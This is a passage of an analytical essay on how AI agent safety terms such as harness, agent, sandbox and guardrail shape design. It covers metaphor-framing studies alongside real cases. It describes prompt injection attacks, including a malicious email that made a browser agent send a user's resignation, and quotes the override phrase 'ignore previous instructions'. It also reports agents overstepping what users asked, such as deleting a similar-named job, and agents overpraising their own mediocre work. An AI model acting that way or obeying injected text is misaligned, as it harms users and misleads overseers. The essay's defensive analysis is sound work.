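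Practitioners in general seem to pay some attention to restraint. *Harness Engineering for Language Agents* sorted 40 papers, benchmarks, protocols and engineering notes by the parts of a harness they emphasised. The academic work more often covered interfaces and evaluation, while the engineering notes more often covered control and governance, including permissions. The sample was selective, so it can't show what most engineers do.

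One remedy is to have one component do the work and another judge it. In March an engineer at Anthropic reported that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that it was much easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. The judge still needed several rounds of correction. In early runs it identified real faults, then found reasons to approve the work anyway.

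Anthropic made a firmer separation in Managed Agents. The first version kept the harness, the session's records and the code that Claude wrote in a single container, along with the user's credentials. A hidden instruction could expose the credentials just by getting Claude to look around the container. Engineers considered giving Claude credentials with narrower powers, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them. Instead they moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where Claude's code can't reach them. For outside services, a separate program fetches the credentials from a vault, and the harness never receives them. Moving the harness also cut the typical wait for Claude's first output by about 60 percent, because a session no longer had to start a container it might not need.

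The United Nations University's report recommends that institutions test a model and its harness together, give tools the least privilege they need and require explicit approval for certain actions. It also recommends that regulators and public buyers, who are outside the team, demand evidence about the harness in proportion to the risk. A buyer could then insist on the email assistant's block even though it lowers the score.

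Macedo could reply that his definition already deals with the problem. Under his fourth condition, a team that relies entirely on the model's obedience hasn't built a harness, however many tasks its agent completes, so distrust of the model is part of what the word means. By contrast, a team that trusted the model completely could supply Chua's "instructions and tools". But Macedo's definition would help only if people adopted it, and the vendors have not agreed on one. It also requires just one control, of any kind, so a team could satisfy it with the cap of 50 tool calls and still let the model decide where every email goes.

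## Agent, employee and insider: describing software as a person at work

Outside computing, an agent is usually somebody who acts for somebody else, as an actor's agent does when negotiating a fee, and people expect the agent to have duties to that person. Computer scientists mean much less by the word. Engineers who write about AI now switch between the two senses, and some go further and describe the software as an employee.

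### Two meanings of "agent"

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, an agent is a function that takes in what has happened so far and returns the next action. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) quotes the standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, which adds that a rational agent picks the action it can expect to score best on its performance measure, given its observations and built-in knowledge.

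Under this definition, an agent can't be loyal or disloyal, because it has no interests apart from its measure. If it does harm, either somebody chose the wrong measure or the agent was bad at maximising the right one.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent can make commitments for the principal, for instance by signing a contract. Human agents have interests of their own, so the law gives them a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the principal's benefit in everything they do as agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that this duty is meant to spare the principal from spelling out every wish in advance, which nobody can do. A programmer can't rely on such a duty, so anything the specification leaves out is missing from the program.

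Economists study the same relationship, starting from the fact that the principal can't see everything the agent does. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies their work to AI. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify whether the agent may use any website, when it must report back or whether it may hand work to other agents. An employee would probably guess most of the answers, and would know not to commit fraud.

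Desai and Riedl found that loyalty and conflicts of interest are missing from computer science's account of agents, and they want developers to include them when training models. A conflict of interest can arise even if the model doesn't want anything. If the operator of the email assistant had a deal with a courier company and told the assistant to recommend it, the assistant would be following its instructions by doing so, but a human agent who did this secretly would be disloyal to the user.

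The usual definitions of an AI agent don't settle which sense applies. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) chose "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which leaves open whose goal it is. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that can work independently "on behalf of the user", a definition Willison criticised as vague. That wording is much closer to the legal sense, and a user could reasonably take it as a promise of loyalty. The picture of a person inside the machine is older than language models. Willison quotes a 1984 interview in which Steve Jobs predicted that computers would become agents, as if there were "a little person inside that box".

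### OpenAI's customer-service worker

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent with a customer-service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The company chose this comparison because it had found that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resembled social engineering, in which an attacker gets past security by deceiving people. The worker wants to serve the employer but talks to strangers all day, and some of them lie about a missing refund or make threats.

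An employer gives such a worker rules, but expects that somebody will eventually talk the worker into breaking them. The employer's computer systems therefore limit the damage. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in a similar position should have, and then building those. Its examples include:

- a limit on how much the worker can refund to a customer
- warnings about emails that look like phishing
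- a check before information leaves, which in ChatGPT either shows the user what the agent is about to send and asks for confirmation, or blocks it and tells the agent to find another way
- a sandbox for the small applications that ChatGPT builds, which asks the user to consent if one of them tries to communicate unexpectedly

Most attacks that OpenAI knows of fail before they reach the listed measures, because the model's training leads it to refuse. That training is a cooperative control, and the listed measures are for cases in which it fails.

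The post also criticises "AI firewalling", in which a program between the agent and the outside world sorts incoming text into malicious and ordinary. OpenAI says these programs usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising a malicious message is as hard for them as recognising a lie, and they often lack the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked 50 percent of the time in testing with a single user request. That result is weak evidence about attacks in general, but the rate is high enough for an attacker who can send several emails.

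OpenAI's advice leads to much the same design as the NCSC's advice about a confusable deputy, but it is more practical because most firms know what they let a new clerk do and have never written a threat model for a language model. A small firm would probably not let someone hired to sort the mail send the accounts to an outsider without a second signature. The email assistant's operator could start with the same restriction.

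The comparison needs care, though, because the user's role in it varies. In the refund example, the user is the customer, whom the employer suspects. When ChatGPT reads somebody's email, it works for the user, and the suspects are the people who wrote the emails. A team that copied the refund example too literally would protect the email assistant from the person it works for.

### The objection to the comparison with scams

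OpenAI had made a looser version of the comparison a few months earlier. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its web browser, said that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", would probably never be fully solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, which people can learn to resist, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, the models' confusion of data with instructions. The Decoder argued that OpenAI was responsible for finding a technical fix, and that the comparison shifted responsibility to users, or at least suggested that it is acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

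OpenAI's advice to users gives this objection some support. *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as a type of social engineering and tells people to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid very broad instructions. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido, interviewed in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), also located the problem in the product. He argued that people are handing authority to software whose designers gave it neither strong isolation nor "a clear permission model".

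Banks teach customers to be careful, but they also delay suspicious payments and cap transfers, so The Decoder's view of scams is too narrow. OpenAI's March post used the scam comparison to argue that whoever builds the system should limit what a deceived agent can do. The comparison can excuse a company or give it more work, depending on whether people think of the scam's victim or the victim's employer.

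The Decoder's claim about the kind of mistake involved is better supported. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan imagine a driver at a fast-food window who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but they say language models do. OpenAI replies in effect that newer models resist such blunt commands better, which is why attackers have turned to persuasion. But its December post described a test in which a user asked the browser agent for an out-of-office reply and a malicious email got it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

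A list of controls for a human assistant would not have covered this. Employers don't forbid assistants to resign on the boss's behalf, because no assistant would think to do so. OpenAI's question is a good start on a list of controls, but a designer also has to ask what the model might do that no employee would.

### The insider

OpenAI describes the agent as an honest worker and strangers as the source of danger. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), advised companies to suspect the worker too, and to treat the most advanced models as insider risks. Security staff use that term for people who already have legitimate access to a company's systems. Nadella's reason was not that models are "necessarily malicious", but that anything powerful enough to be useful inside a company may also err or fall under an attacker's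 control. He evidently expected some readers to take the term as an accusation.

For decades, companies have managed powerful insiders by establishing who each person is, limiting what that person can reach, keeping records and setting boundaries. Nadella wants the same controls for models, placed outside the model, and calls this separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He argues that a company should decide for itself what a model may do, that records of what the model did should not depend on its own account, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

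In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) uses the example of a bank to distinguish ability from authority. A brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account just for being capable. Neely complains that when most companies install an AI system, they settle both what it can do and what it is allowed to do with one click.

In December 2025 OpenAI had said its goal was for people to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Nadella concluded that the most trustworthy system would be the one "that enables us to trust the model the least". The two statements conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI was describing a model that deserves reliance, while Nadella used "trust" roughly as the designers of security kernels did, to mean reliance that a good design keeps to a minimum. A company could want both, but which it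 wanted first would affect how it spent its money.

Nadella also advises more suspicion of models than companies apply to their staff. He wrote that "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start", and few firms could keep employees if they treated them that way. The comparison with employees supplies familiar tools, such as identity checks and logs, but it doesn't account for this level of suspicion. Nadella's stated reason is that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights.

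He says a company can't outsource responsibility, whatever assurances the model's provider gives. That is sound advice for a company that uses AI, and it also suits companies that supply AI to others, as Microsoft does.

### "Approve", "auto", "full access" and "dangerously"

Coding agents ask their users to authorize actions many times a day. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the permission settings for Claude Code, and OpenAI describes those for Codex. These settings determine who must agree before a command runs. They are separate from sandbox modes, which limit what the command can reach.

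| Wording | Who decides whether a risky action goes ahead | Whom the wording makes responsible |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" | The user, one action at a time | The user |
| "Auto" in Codex | The user, when Codex needs to edit outside the project or use the network | The user, for the exceptions |
| "Auto" in Claude Code | A second model, in most cases | Unclear |
| "Full access" in Codex | The agent | Whoever granted the access |
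| Names containing "dangerously" | The agent, with a few exceptions in Claude Code | The user, explicitly |

The word "approve" casts the user as a manager signing off on work. If an approved command deletes a week's work, the record shows that a person agreed to it. But that agreement means little if approval fatigue has led the user to stop reading the requests. *From "human in the loop" to "human with agent in the loop"* (2026) objects to another common phrase for such oversight, "human in the loop", on the grounds that it cedes authority to the machines. It prefers to say that the loop belongs to people, who recruit agents to join the team. This wording gives people a better role, but it wouldn't change how many approvals they read.

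"Auto" is the least informative of these words. In Codex, the "Auto" preset lets the agent work freely inside the project and sends the user any request to go further. Codex has a separate setting, "auto_review", that passes those requests to a reviewer agent instead. In Claude Code, "auto" means that a model reviews the requests. A programmer who moved from Codex to Claude Code and chose the mode with the familiar name would hand over to a model most of the decisions that Codex had left to them.

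Claude Code's "default" setting also no longer matches its name. It still selects Manual mode, in which the user reviews most actions, although recent versions normally start in auto mode. Somebody who typed "default" to get the standard behaviour would get a stricter mode instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". This wording borrows the legal sense of an agent, but the arrangement gives Claude two jobs that a careful employer would keep separate. One Claude asks for permission and another grants it. One of Nadella's principles is that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. Anthropic addresses this problem by restricting what the reviewing model sees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer reads the user's messages and the proposed actions,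 but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it. The reviewer also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker's text would be.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and exceed what the user wanted, it may make an honest mistake, an attacker may have redirected it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. The company said it hadn't seen the last in practice. The reviewer is mainly tuned to catch the first two, which involve neither an attacker nor a malicious agent. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's.

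In tests on 52 real overeager actions, the reviewer let about nine (17 percent) through. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a much larger sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. In law, this would be a question about the scope of an agent's authority. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backward for those who read every request carefully.

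The documentation describes another weakness. If a user tells Claude not to publish any changes yet, the reviewer treats this as a reason to block publishing them. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the software may have deleted that message to save space. Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to write an enforced rule that blocks the action.

In Codex, OpenAI uses "full access" to mean no sandbox and no approval requests, although the underlying setting has "danger" in its name. "Full access" sounds like a promotion because it describes what the agent gains and leaves out what the user gives up.

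The option names are blunter. Claude Code has `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Codex has `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. On first use, Claude Code also shows a dialog that asks the user to accept responsibility for what happens without permission checks. It saves the answer, so later sessions skip the dialog. Even then, Claude Code normally prompts the user before certain deletions, such as erasing their whole home folder. To remove that prompt as well, the user sets a variable whose name includes `EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY`.

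These names may work better as disclaimers than as deterrents. Anthropic built auto mode partly for people who were already using the "dangerous" option despite its name. OpenAI also lets users replace its long option with `--yolo`, short for "you only live once", which makes light of the warning.

Other companies describe trust as something the user gives. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes a mode called "Bypass (trust all)". According to IBM's *Auto-approve*, people should use the feature only for actions they "fully trust", and Snowflake's *Permission modes* recommends its version only in "trusted contexts". Salesforce's wording is the closest to the security sense, because a user who switches off every check relies on everything, whether or not it deserves trust. Under IBM's wording, the user has to judge which actions deserve trust, which is harder to do before seeing them.

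### Many copies of one worker

The comparison with an employee is weakest where an employer relies on consequences. A clerk who gives away refunds may lose a bonus or the job, and knowing this makes most clerks careful. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. Desai and Riedl agree that penalties don't suit software, but they are more optimistic because software can be controlled in other ways. An agent that shops online has to send its requests through the channels a shop provides for other programs, and the shop can refuse an order there. They argue that such limits can be stronger than the discipline the law applies to people.

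Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was liable when its chatbot promised a customer a price that the airline didn't want to offer. A human employee might have shared the blame, but a chatbot has no money or career to lose, so all the blame falls on people and companies.

A worker also has a reputation, which helps an employer predict what the worker will do. A model has test results and a record of past use, but they describe one version. The developer can replace that version overnight, and the new one may behave differently under the same name.

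The largest difference between a worker and an AI agent is that the agent can run as many separate copies at once. Suppose a shop caps refunds at $50 each, and a fraudster finds a story that works half the time. A clerk who takes 60 calls a day could lose at most about $1,500 a day to it, and would probably become suspicious after hearing the same story a few times. An agent might handle 1,000 such conversations in an afternoon, each in a copy with no access to the others. The shop would lose about $25,000 without any single refund exceeding the cap. The cap had worked partly because clerks are slow, which nobody had needed to write down. A shop that replaced its clerks with an agent would also need a limit on total refunds, say $1,000 a day, after which the software passes every request to a person.

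A second signature also adds less protection when both signers are copies of one model. If a false story fools each of two clerks one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, it fools both of them one time in 100. Two copies of one model may well be fooled together, so the rate would stay near one in ten. This is a good reason for Nadella's rule that no important outcome should depend on a single model, although models from different companies may share weaknesses too.

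Copies of an agent share improvements. After OpenAI's tests uncovered a new class of attacks, the company trained a version of its browser agent to resist them and gave it to every Atlas user. No employer can retrain a whole workforce this way, but any new weakness in the update would also have reached every user.

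## Does wording change what engineers build?

David C's colleagues misunderstood prompt injection because of its name, but only an experiment could show whether another name would have changed what they built. Psychologists have run many experiments that change only the wording, mostly to study political opinions. The best known is about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the others read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students wrote down what Addison should do. Two people who didn't know which version each student had read then sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and social reform, such as better schools.

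Among the students who gave a usable answer, 74 percent of the "beast" readers favoured enforcement, compared with 56 percent of the "virus" readers. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 percent named the metaphor, while most named the statistics.

In another experiment, the two reports differed by a single word in the opening sentence, and the gap was about as large. Other participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with no metaphor. The synonym task did not affect their answers, so the word seems to matter only when it describes crime.

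The word also affected what people wanted to find out. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked readers to choose one of four topics to investigate before recommending anything, and 40 percent of "beast" readers chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of "virus" readers. When the metaphor came at the end of the report they read, it had no detectable effect on their choice. The effect of the word on what people investigate is close to what Schön meant by setting a problem. An engineer who hears "sandbox" might study how programs escape but not what the agent can send to an approved address.

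Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" pushed people towards enforcement or "virus" pushed them away from it. They also noticed that later phrases in the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", could support either metaphor. They added a neutral version in which crime was a "problem", and wrote a second set of reports without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they asked people to rank five policies before and after reading.

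Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. In the two that measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, too few to rule out a small effect. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 967, and analysed answers from 1,026 people in the fourth. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

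Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, had come to mean something different to people. In an earlier survey, people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). By 2014 the rating had fallen to 37, but Steen and colleagues had still counted the policy as enforcement, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had before them. With the policy counted as reform and data from both laboratories combined, 34.0 percent of "beast" readers chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 percent of "virus" readers.

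This reply is only partly convincing. The earlier rating came from just 35 people, and the result is fragile because reclassifying one answer changes its direction. With the old classification, the combined data pointed the other way, with "virus" readers more in favour of enforcement.

Their final experiment is better evidence because it left out that policy. The 521 participants chose between more street patrols and school reform. Among "beast" readers, 61 percent chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of "virus" readers.

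| Experiment | People in the comparison | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, metaphor repeated, own suggestions | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word at the start, own suggestions | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, one word at the start, topic to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, one word at the end, topic to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| 2014, Steen and colleagues' largest, first choice of five policies | 697 | 53% | 55% |
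| 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The metaphor probably has some effect, but a smaller one than the 2011 results suggested. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that year that it mattered more than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. In the final 2015 experiment, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

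### Single words and whole descriptions

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined the results of 91 experiments, which had 34,783 participants in total. It included only experiments that compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical version, so it left out the 2011 crime study but included the four experiments by Steen and colleagues. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary).

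For the 55 experiments that tested metaphorical words, the effect was only 0.04. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read the metaphor would have about a 51 percent chance of giving an answer closer to what it implied than a randomly chosen person who didn't read it. If the metaphor had no effect, the chance would be 50 percent.

The other 36 experiments tested what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, and the average effect was 0.22. For example, a journalist can treat an election as a race by reporting who is ahead in the polls, without using any racing words. A design document organised entirely around containment might therefore influence engineers more than the word "sandbox" in its title. But an article about polls also gives readers different information from one about policies, which may be what they are responding to.

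Within those averages, metaphorical words had an effect of 0.27 on people's beliefs, such as whom they blamed or how serious they thought a threat was, but only 0.03 on attitudes, such as which policy they preferred. The larger figure is more relevant here, because the complaints about "guardrail" and "prompt injection" are mostly about beliefs. The staff at dxw, for example, worried that clients would think a failure was impossible.

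A false belief may not lead an engineer to design a bad product. Only ten of the 91 experiments measured what people intended to do, and none measured what they did. The combined effect in those ten could easily have been zero. Across all the experiments, the average effect was larger in journal articles (0.13) than in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter (0.05). That difference could be due to chance, but it may also mean that experiments that found no effect were less likely to be published in a journal.

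### Names for AI systems

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested different names for decision-making software. In one experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "robot", "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model", and rated how complex, controllable and humanlike it seemed and how well it would do 13 tasks compared with a person. In the other experiment, 622 people read about a system that either assigned factory maintenance work or evaluated an employee's customer calls. The text called the system by one of six terms or "a manager".

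The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it, although the rest of the description stayed the same. But each term had only about 40 participants in the first experiment, and each combination of term and task had about 44 in the second. Langer and colleagues also excluded people who couldn't remember which term they had seen, so the results describe readers who had noticed the word.

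They expected the term to matter because people in such studies often learn almost nothing else about a system. A manager comparing products from a list of features may be in a similar position, while the engineer who installs the product can read the documentation and test it. If the word affects designs, it may do so mainly through the people who decide what to buy.

A name that promises a lot can also disappoint people later. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a trip with a chatbot. They told some participants it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others that it was modelled on a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A control group saw no comparison. The chatbot was actually a person typing replies without knowing which description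 the participant had seen.

The main analysis covered 140 people. Before the conversation, those who had heard the competent-sounding descriptions, "executive" or "professional", expected the chatbot to be easier to use than those who had heard "toddler" or "teenager" (an average of 3.10 out of 5, compared with 2.41). But after the conversation, the "toddler" and "teenager" groups were more willing to keep using it (4.25, compared with 3.42). How competent the description sounded accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in their answers, a far larger effect than the average in the political experiments.

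In a separate study, Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more interested in trying a system if its description made it sound competent. So a company could attract customers with an impressive name and then lose some of them once they used the product. Customers probably have a harder time finding out that a safety control falls short of its name. People who use a travel chatbot learn within minutes whether it is any good, but a firm may run a guardrail for years before anybody attacks it, and may not notice if an attack succeeds.

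### Designers who copy an example

David Jansson and Steven Smith came closer to testing what engineers build. In *Design Fixation* (1991), they asked engineering students to design things such as a car rack for bicycles or a coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Students who also saw a flawed example design were more likely to use its features, including the flaws, in their own designs. With the coffee cup, they did so even though the instructions ruled out some of those features. Jansson and Smith found a similar tendency in professional engineers.

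These studies changed a drawing rather than any wording, so their results are only indirect evidence about wording. They may even be evidence against the idea that wording matters, because they suggest that engineers are influenced by whatever design they see first. A developer who starts from OpenAI's sample code for catching homework questions will probably build a filter, and might well have done so even if OpenAI had called it a checkpoint instead of a guardrail.

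### The case that the words make little difference

Brigitte Nerlich, who has written for years about metaphors in genetics, had to ask Claude what a footnote in one of Anthropic's reports on Claude Mythos meant. The footnote mentioned exploits, a testing harness and a sandbox. In Making Science Public's *Sandboxes and moats* (2026), she concluded that software metaphors such as "sandbox" are "essentially neutral". They confuse outsiders but, once explained, simply describe how things work.

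Nerlich took a different view of words she associated with economics. She thought "leverage", "pipeline" and "harness" imply that AI is mainly a means of extracting value. Trivedy's description of harness engineering as a way to turn models into "work engines" fits this reading well. But earlier in her post, Nerlich had explained the "harness" in Anthropic's footnote as a test setup, an ordinary software term unrelated to making money from the model. If "harness" can be neutral in a footnote about testing and loaded in a product announcement, the word alone doesn't imply that view of AI. Nerlich was also interpreting texts, and didn't test how readers understood them.

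Engineers may no longer notice the metaphor. Someone who has used sandboxes for ten years probably thinks of restricted files and blocked connections, not of children playing. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, combined earlier experiments and found a weak overall effect on attitudes, with a correlation of 0.07. The correlation rose to 0.42 when the metaphor was new, came early, stood alone and described something familiar. "Sandbox" has been a technical term for more than thirty years, so on this evidence it should have much less influence than "harness", which became a common word for agent software only recently.

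On the other hand, people can be influenced by a metaphor they haven't noticed. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that metaphors for crime, such as calling it a beast, affected even people who couldn't remember them afterwards. But those people still knew what a beast was and how people deal with one. An engineer who has learned a technical definition of "sandbox" may think only of that definition, not of a playground.

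Even then, the word could affect the design by serving as a search term. Most of what vendors sell as guardrails is filtering, as the comparison of four products showed, so an engineer whose manager asks for guardrails may search for that word, find filters and install one. The image of a roadside barrier plays no part in this, and any other name the industry used for filters would have the same effect.

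Development effort and existing tools may also explain both the design and the word. A filter is often easy to add because a developer can put it around a finished product, whereas restricting an agent's permissions may mean rebuilding the tools it uses. A company that has built a filter for this reason then needs a friendly name for it. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the name had led the company to choose a filter instead of restricting permissions. Wahbe and colleagues left reads unrestricted in their basic sandbox to save running time, and the word "sandboxing" doesn't seem to have influenced that decision.

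Engineers also have more chances to correct a first impression than participants in a five-minute survey. They write tests, review one another's designs and read about other companies' failures. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out in a review of framing research that people can always describe an issue to themselves differently, and a good security review more or less requires engineers to do so.

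### The case from law and policy

Matthijs Maas argues that metaphors matter a great deal, though mainly in government. His review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, lists 55 comparisons for AI, from "brain" to "weapon". It describes how, at five stages, such comparisons can influence which technologies people develop, how scholars study them, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials frame those problems, and how legislators and courts respond.

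Maas's best-known example is "cyberspace". For more than a decade, the American military described the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. He reports that this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. "Information superhighway" would have suggested public investment and federal regulation instead.

Some of Maas's examples involve engineers. After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, people began describing electric vehicles as computers on wheels, and scholars have argued that this helped keep engineers interested during a difficult period for the industry. In the Soviet Union, official philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. According to Maas, researchers there came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than thinking machines, and put their effort into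 managing large systems.

These histories involve real institutions and large sums of money, which no survey can reproduce. But nobody can rerun them with a different word to check whether the wording mattered. The American military had its own reasons to want a larger role in cybersecurity and might have found another metaphor if "cyberspace" had not been available. Engineers may have stayed with electric cars because batteries and electronics were improving.

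Maas notes that most people still preferred law and order when they read that crime was a virus, though by a smaller majority. That is true of the main results, but in the one-word experiment, one way of counting the answers left only a minority of "virus" readers in favour of enforcement. Many people in that experiment had simply asked for more police, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked what the police were for. Some answered that they were there to prevent crime or set an example. With those answers counted as reform, 59 percent of "beast" readers favoured enforcement, compared with 37 percent of "virus" readers.

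Maas's argument is strongest where a word has legal consequences. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a court treats a chatbot as something like a search engine, its developer may have some of this protection. If the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content, the developer may be liable for that content. The comparison a judge accepts could therefore determine whether a product is profitable, even if the company's engineers reject that comparison.

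The same could happen with controls. If a law required "guardrails" and a court took that to mean filters, companies would build filters. Engineers would then be responding to the risk of a fine, regardless of the image the word brought to mind. A clear definition in the law would remove most of this effect. Maas warns that without one, courts often read terms in their ordinary sense, which may not be what experts mean.

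There is less research on the vocabulary of AI safety. In Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, Nerlich surveyed recent research and found no academic analysis of the metaphors in talk about "guardrails" or "alignment". She quoted a joke by Jack Stilgoe about a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether it wouldn't be better to move to a different path. His question also applies to design, because a team asked for guardrails may not consider leaving out the dangerous feature.

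Nerlich also described a study by Cheng and co-authors, who collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. People whose metaphors made AI sound warm and competent were more likely to trust it and use it. But the participants chose their own metaphors, and those who already trusted AI would naturally have chosen more favorable ones.

### A test on engineers

The crime and chatbot experiments used students and people recruited online, who didn't have to build anything. Researchers could test whether these words affect the controls that working engineers build by giving them the same design brief and changing only the term.

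The email assistant would make a good test case. The brief would describe the assistant and explain that a small firm wants to use it safely. It would ask one group of engineers for a sandbox and others for guardrails, a harness or simply "controls". The term should appear at the start of the brief, because the crime metaphor had no detectable effect when it came at the end. Each engineer should see only one version, because anyone who saw two would guess the purpose.

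Reviewers would then score the designs without knowing which term each engineer had read. They would record whether a design included instructions in the prompt, a filter, approval by a person or an enforced limit on outgoing mail, and whether it withheld permission to send mail altogether. They could also check each design against some specific failures:

- a stranger's email that asks for the firm's accounts
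- a message to the wrong Jordan
- code that sends data out without using the mail server

The dispute over neighbourhood watch programmes suggests that, to inform the scoring, the researchers should ask a separate group of engineers what they understand by each term at about the same time as the experiment. They also shouldn't assume that "controls" is neutral. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in 2015 that replacing "beast" with "problem" also changed how vivid and serious the report sounded.

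Two further changes to the brief would help separate the explanations. Every engineer would have 100 hours to divide among the same possible measures, and the brief would list how long each would take. An enforced limit on outgoing mail would take 10 hours in half the briefs and 60 in the other half. Half the engineers would also read a definition of the term as any measure that limits, checks or records what the assistant does.

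Suppose that without the definition, 60 percent of engineers asked for a sandbox include the limit on outgoing mail, compared with 45 percent of those asked for guardrails. If the definition closes the gap, the engineers had probably taken "guardrails" as a request for filters, and companies could solve the problem by adding a sentence to their briefs. If the gap remains, the word affects how engineers think about the task even when they know what it covers. If the higher price cuts the figure to 20 percent in both groups, cost matters much more than the choice of word.

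The number of engineers needed depends on how large a difference would matter. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent, researchers would need nearly 400 engineers for each term. To find out whether a definition removes a difference of that size, they would need about four times as many. Detecting an effect as small as Brugman and colleagues' average for metaphorical words would take nearly 10,000 engineers for each term, which is hardly practical. An effect that small would make little difference to any one team, though it might add up across an industry.

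A one-day design exercise also leaves out much of what happens in a real project, where colleagues might correct the first engineer's mistake or might all work from the same misleading title for months. Researchers could study this by having small teams review and revise the designs, then scoring the revised versions.

Giving the same briefs to coding agents would be much cheaper. Engineers already leave some of this work to agents, as Lopopolo's team did when it had Codex write its own missing guardrails. Researchers could run each version of the brief thousands of times, enough to detect a very small effect. The results would show whether teams that let agents design controls need to be careful about what they call those controls, but not how people respond to the words.
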